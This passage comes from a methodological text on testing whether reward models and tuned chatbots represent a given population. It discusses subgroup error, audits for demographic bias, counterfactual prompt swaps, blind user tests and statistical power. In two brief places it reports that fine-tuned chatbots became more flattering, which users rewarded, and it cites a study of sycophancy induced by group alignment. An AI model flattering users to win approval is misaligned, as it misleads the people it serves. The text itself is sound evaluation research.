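In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a population is made up of two equal groups. In the first group, 80% prefer reply A, and in the second 20% do, so A has 50% support overall. A model reverses the two groups, predicting 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction is still exactly right at 50%, although it is off by 60 points in each group.

A model with no information about the groups would predict 50% for everyone. It too would match the overall population figure exactly, despite being off by 30 points in each group. Only the subgroup figures can distinguish these models from one that gets both groups right.

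The choice of measure also matters for subgroups. In *Population Fidelity*, the average score for matching people's answers was 0.171 for students and 0.274 for retired people, though the paper had little data on students. Agreement on the center of the answers varied much less between groups, so measuring only that agreement would have missed most of the differences.

Developers often report the error for the worst-served subgroup. This is sensible, but that error partly reflects luck. Suppose a model is exactly right about ten subgroups, each with evenly split opinion and a sample of 50 people. Sampling error alone would typically make the worst of the ten look about 13 percentage points off. Developers should therefore report each subgroup's sample size next to its error.

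### What audits of existing models have found

In the audit of seven open reward models mentioned earlier, Elle measured how well each model's scores matched the opinions of different groups. After converting the scores into shares, Elle calculated

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − D / D_max)

Here D is the distance between the model's shares and the group's, and D_max is the largest possible distance. A perfect match scores 1. For questions whose answers have a natural order, Elle used a distance that measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to match. For other questions, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two.

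Alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a group splits 70 to 30, a model that scores both answers equally has an alignment of 0.83 on the Jensen–Shannon measure. A model that favors the majority's answer but predicts a 95 to 5 split gets 0.71, and one that reverses the split gets 0.66. A model that has learned nothing can therefore score higher than one that has learned what the majority wants, and some of Pythia's lead may come from giving answers more similar scores.

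The ordering of groups is more informative, because it compares groups under the same model. The rank correlation between the seven models' orderings averaged 0.67, as reported earlier, but it varied widely depending on how the groups were defined. It was highest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), and much lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3).

Elle also ran two stereotype tests. In one, BBQ, some questions don't give enough information to answer, such as which of two men planted a bomb when all we know is their religions. Beaver never scored "impossible to tell" as the best answer to these questions, while the two Pythia models tended to. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. In the other test, StereoSet, some models scored irrelevant sentences as high as sensible ones, which suggests they were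 too weak for the test to reveal much about stereotypes.

If a population prefers stereotyped replies, a reward model that represents it faithfully will prefer them too, so these tests don't measure representation. The developer has to decide whether to filter those replies out.

Elle tried to steer the scores for 180 groups by adding to the prompt a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without steering. On StereoSet, steering made two of the models more likely to prefer stereotypes.

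Steering can move scores towards a group's real answers and overshoot them, so a larger effect wouldn't have shown that the model represents the group. If 60% of a group prefer X and steering moves the prediction from 50% to 90%, the error grows from 10 percentage points to 30. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend comparing how far the predictions are from the group's real answers before and after steering.

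Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer audits have since appeared. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models and studied five of them, from about 2024, in more depth. One of the five, Skywork 8B, looked neutral on StereoSet because its biases canceled out, much like the errors in the example of two groups. It preferred the sentence that contradicts a stereotype in 49% of pairs overall, but in 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race, and 60% for religion.

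ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female versions of the same sentences in one test, but on StereoSet it preferred the gender stereotype in about two thirds of pairs. Rewording the prompt changed another model's overall StereoSet result from 59% to 45%. One test with one wording is therefore not enough to call a model unbiased.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a reward model represents the population it names either. Across 24 models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between demographic groups' average scores in all eight top models it covers, although the gaps were noticeably smaller in two.

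Neither of these audits repeats Elle's comparison with public opinion. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) comes closer, using language models that rate texts. All 12 instruction-tuned models agreed best with college graduates when judging politeness, but nine agreed best with people who had at most a high school education when judging offensiveness. Elle's finding that reward models best fit people with less formal education may also depend on which questions are asked.

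### Changing only who the prompt mentions

A more controlled test keeps the reply identical and changes one demographic detail in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a newer Skywork reward model, using prompts for which race or gender shouldn't affect the answer. The same reply scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person than when it mentioned a Black person in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher with the male version of the prompt than with the female version in 73.8%.

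The average difference was about 0.24 points for both race and gender. A constant difference does no harm in ordinary training, which compares replies to the same prompt. But the difference depended on who the reply was written for. Replies written for prompts about men scored 0.38 higher under the male prompt than under the female prompt, while those written for prompts about women scored 0.09 higher. The reward model therefore favored replies tailored to the gender in the prompt, and training can amplify this preference. When Demir and colleagues trained a language model with these scores in the usual way, its treatment of the groups diverged.

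The test covered one reward model, two races and two genders. A developer testing a national model could swap "I live in Auckland" for "I live in Toronto" in a question about cooking rice, and the ranking of replies should stay the same. The ranking may reasonably change for a question about tax or local customs, so people from the population should help decide which prompts to include.

### Testing the chatbot on people

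People use the chatbot, not the reward model, so the final test should involve conversations. In PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM described earlier, Kirk and colleagues didn't tell the returning participants which of the four chatbots was which. One was a generic Llama model. Another had been fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences pooled together, and a third also had a learned embedding for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt. (The fine-tuning used preferences directly, without a separate reward model.)

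After one reply from each, participants chose the individually tuned chatbot 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the generic one 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned chatbot 5.8 points higher than the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that participants shared, but without the pooled chatbot as a control, all of it would have looked like successful personalization.

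Some of the gain also came from length. The fine-tuned chatbots wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled chatbot's advantage, but the individually tuned chatbot kept a significant lead over the generic one. Fine-tuning also made the chatbots more flattering, which participants rewarded.

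These participants supplied the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how new people would respond. To test a population model, the developer should recruit New Zealanders who took no part in training and have them compare chatbots tuned on New Zealand, Canadian and pooled preferences, keeping the replies similar in length. The developer should also choose the main outcome in advance. In PRISM-X, the chatbot people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72% of the time, but both measures agreed much less with behavior, such as which chatbot people wrote to first.

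Simulated users are a poor substitute for real people at this stage. They often miss individuals' favorites, and in PRISM-X the chatbots' replies to them were 1.25 points more opinionated on a ten-point scale than the replies to real people. A developer who tests with simulated users would therefore see somewhat different behavior from what real people will get.

Tuning a model for a group can also change its behavior in unintended ways. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) proposes testing for this with prompts that don't mention the user's group, and applies the test to 156 combinations of model, group and training method. The risk may vary by trait. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), models tuned on women's feedback about toxicity became less toxic than those tuned on men's, with no detectable change in emotional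 awareness.

### How much data a small gain needs

If a model predicts 60% of 200 independent comparisons correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 7 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 53% and 67%.

Comparisons from the same person are not independent, because a model that predicts one of a person's choices wrongly is more likely to get that person's other choices wrong. With m comparisons per person and a correlation of ρ between the model's successes on the same person, the effective number of comparisons is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 200 comparisons come from ten people and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of 69 independent comparisons and a margin of error of about 12 points. Developers can estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling respondents,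 keeping each person's comparisons together.

Testing two models on the same comparisons is more efficient, because only the comparisons on which their predictions differ count. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, if the models' predictions differ on 20% of them. The last column is based on 20 comparisons per person and the same divisor of 2.9.

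| True gain in accuracy | Independent comparisons | People, with 20 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,700 | 250 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 570 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 2,300 |

PRISM has about 27 participants from a typical country, which is too few to show whether a new training method improves that country's model by one to three points. Many of the differences between the methods described earlier are this size.

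### What to publish

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting, which covers the aim, the people, the way researchers collected judgments and replies, and the measure of success. A developer who writes that a reward model "represents population P" should publish:

- the definition of P, the recruitment method, languages and dates, and whether respondents answered for themselves or for everyone
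- the numbers of people and comparisons used for training and for testing, and how the candidate responses were produced
- the base model and any global model, with the results of checks for inherited values and of attempts to recover a planted difference
- accuracy on new people, with a margin based on resampling respondents, next to the global model's accuracy and the estimated ceiling
- the full table of every population's model on every population, including the unflattering cells
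- predicted and real shares of opinion, with the sampling error of the real ones
- the error for each subgroup and the number of people behind it
- the results of demographic prompt swaps, and of blind tests in which new members of P used the resulting chatbot
- the test plan, written before anyone saw the results, and the date when the developer will ask a new sample the same questions
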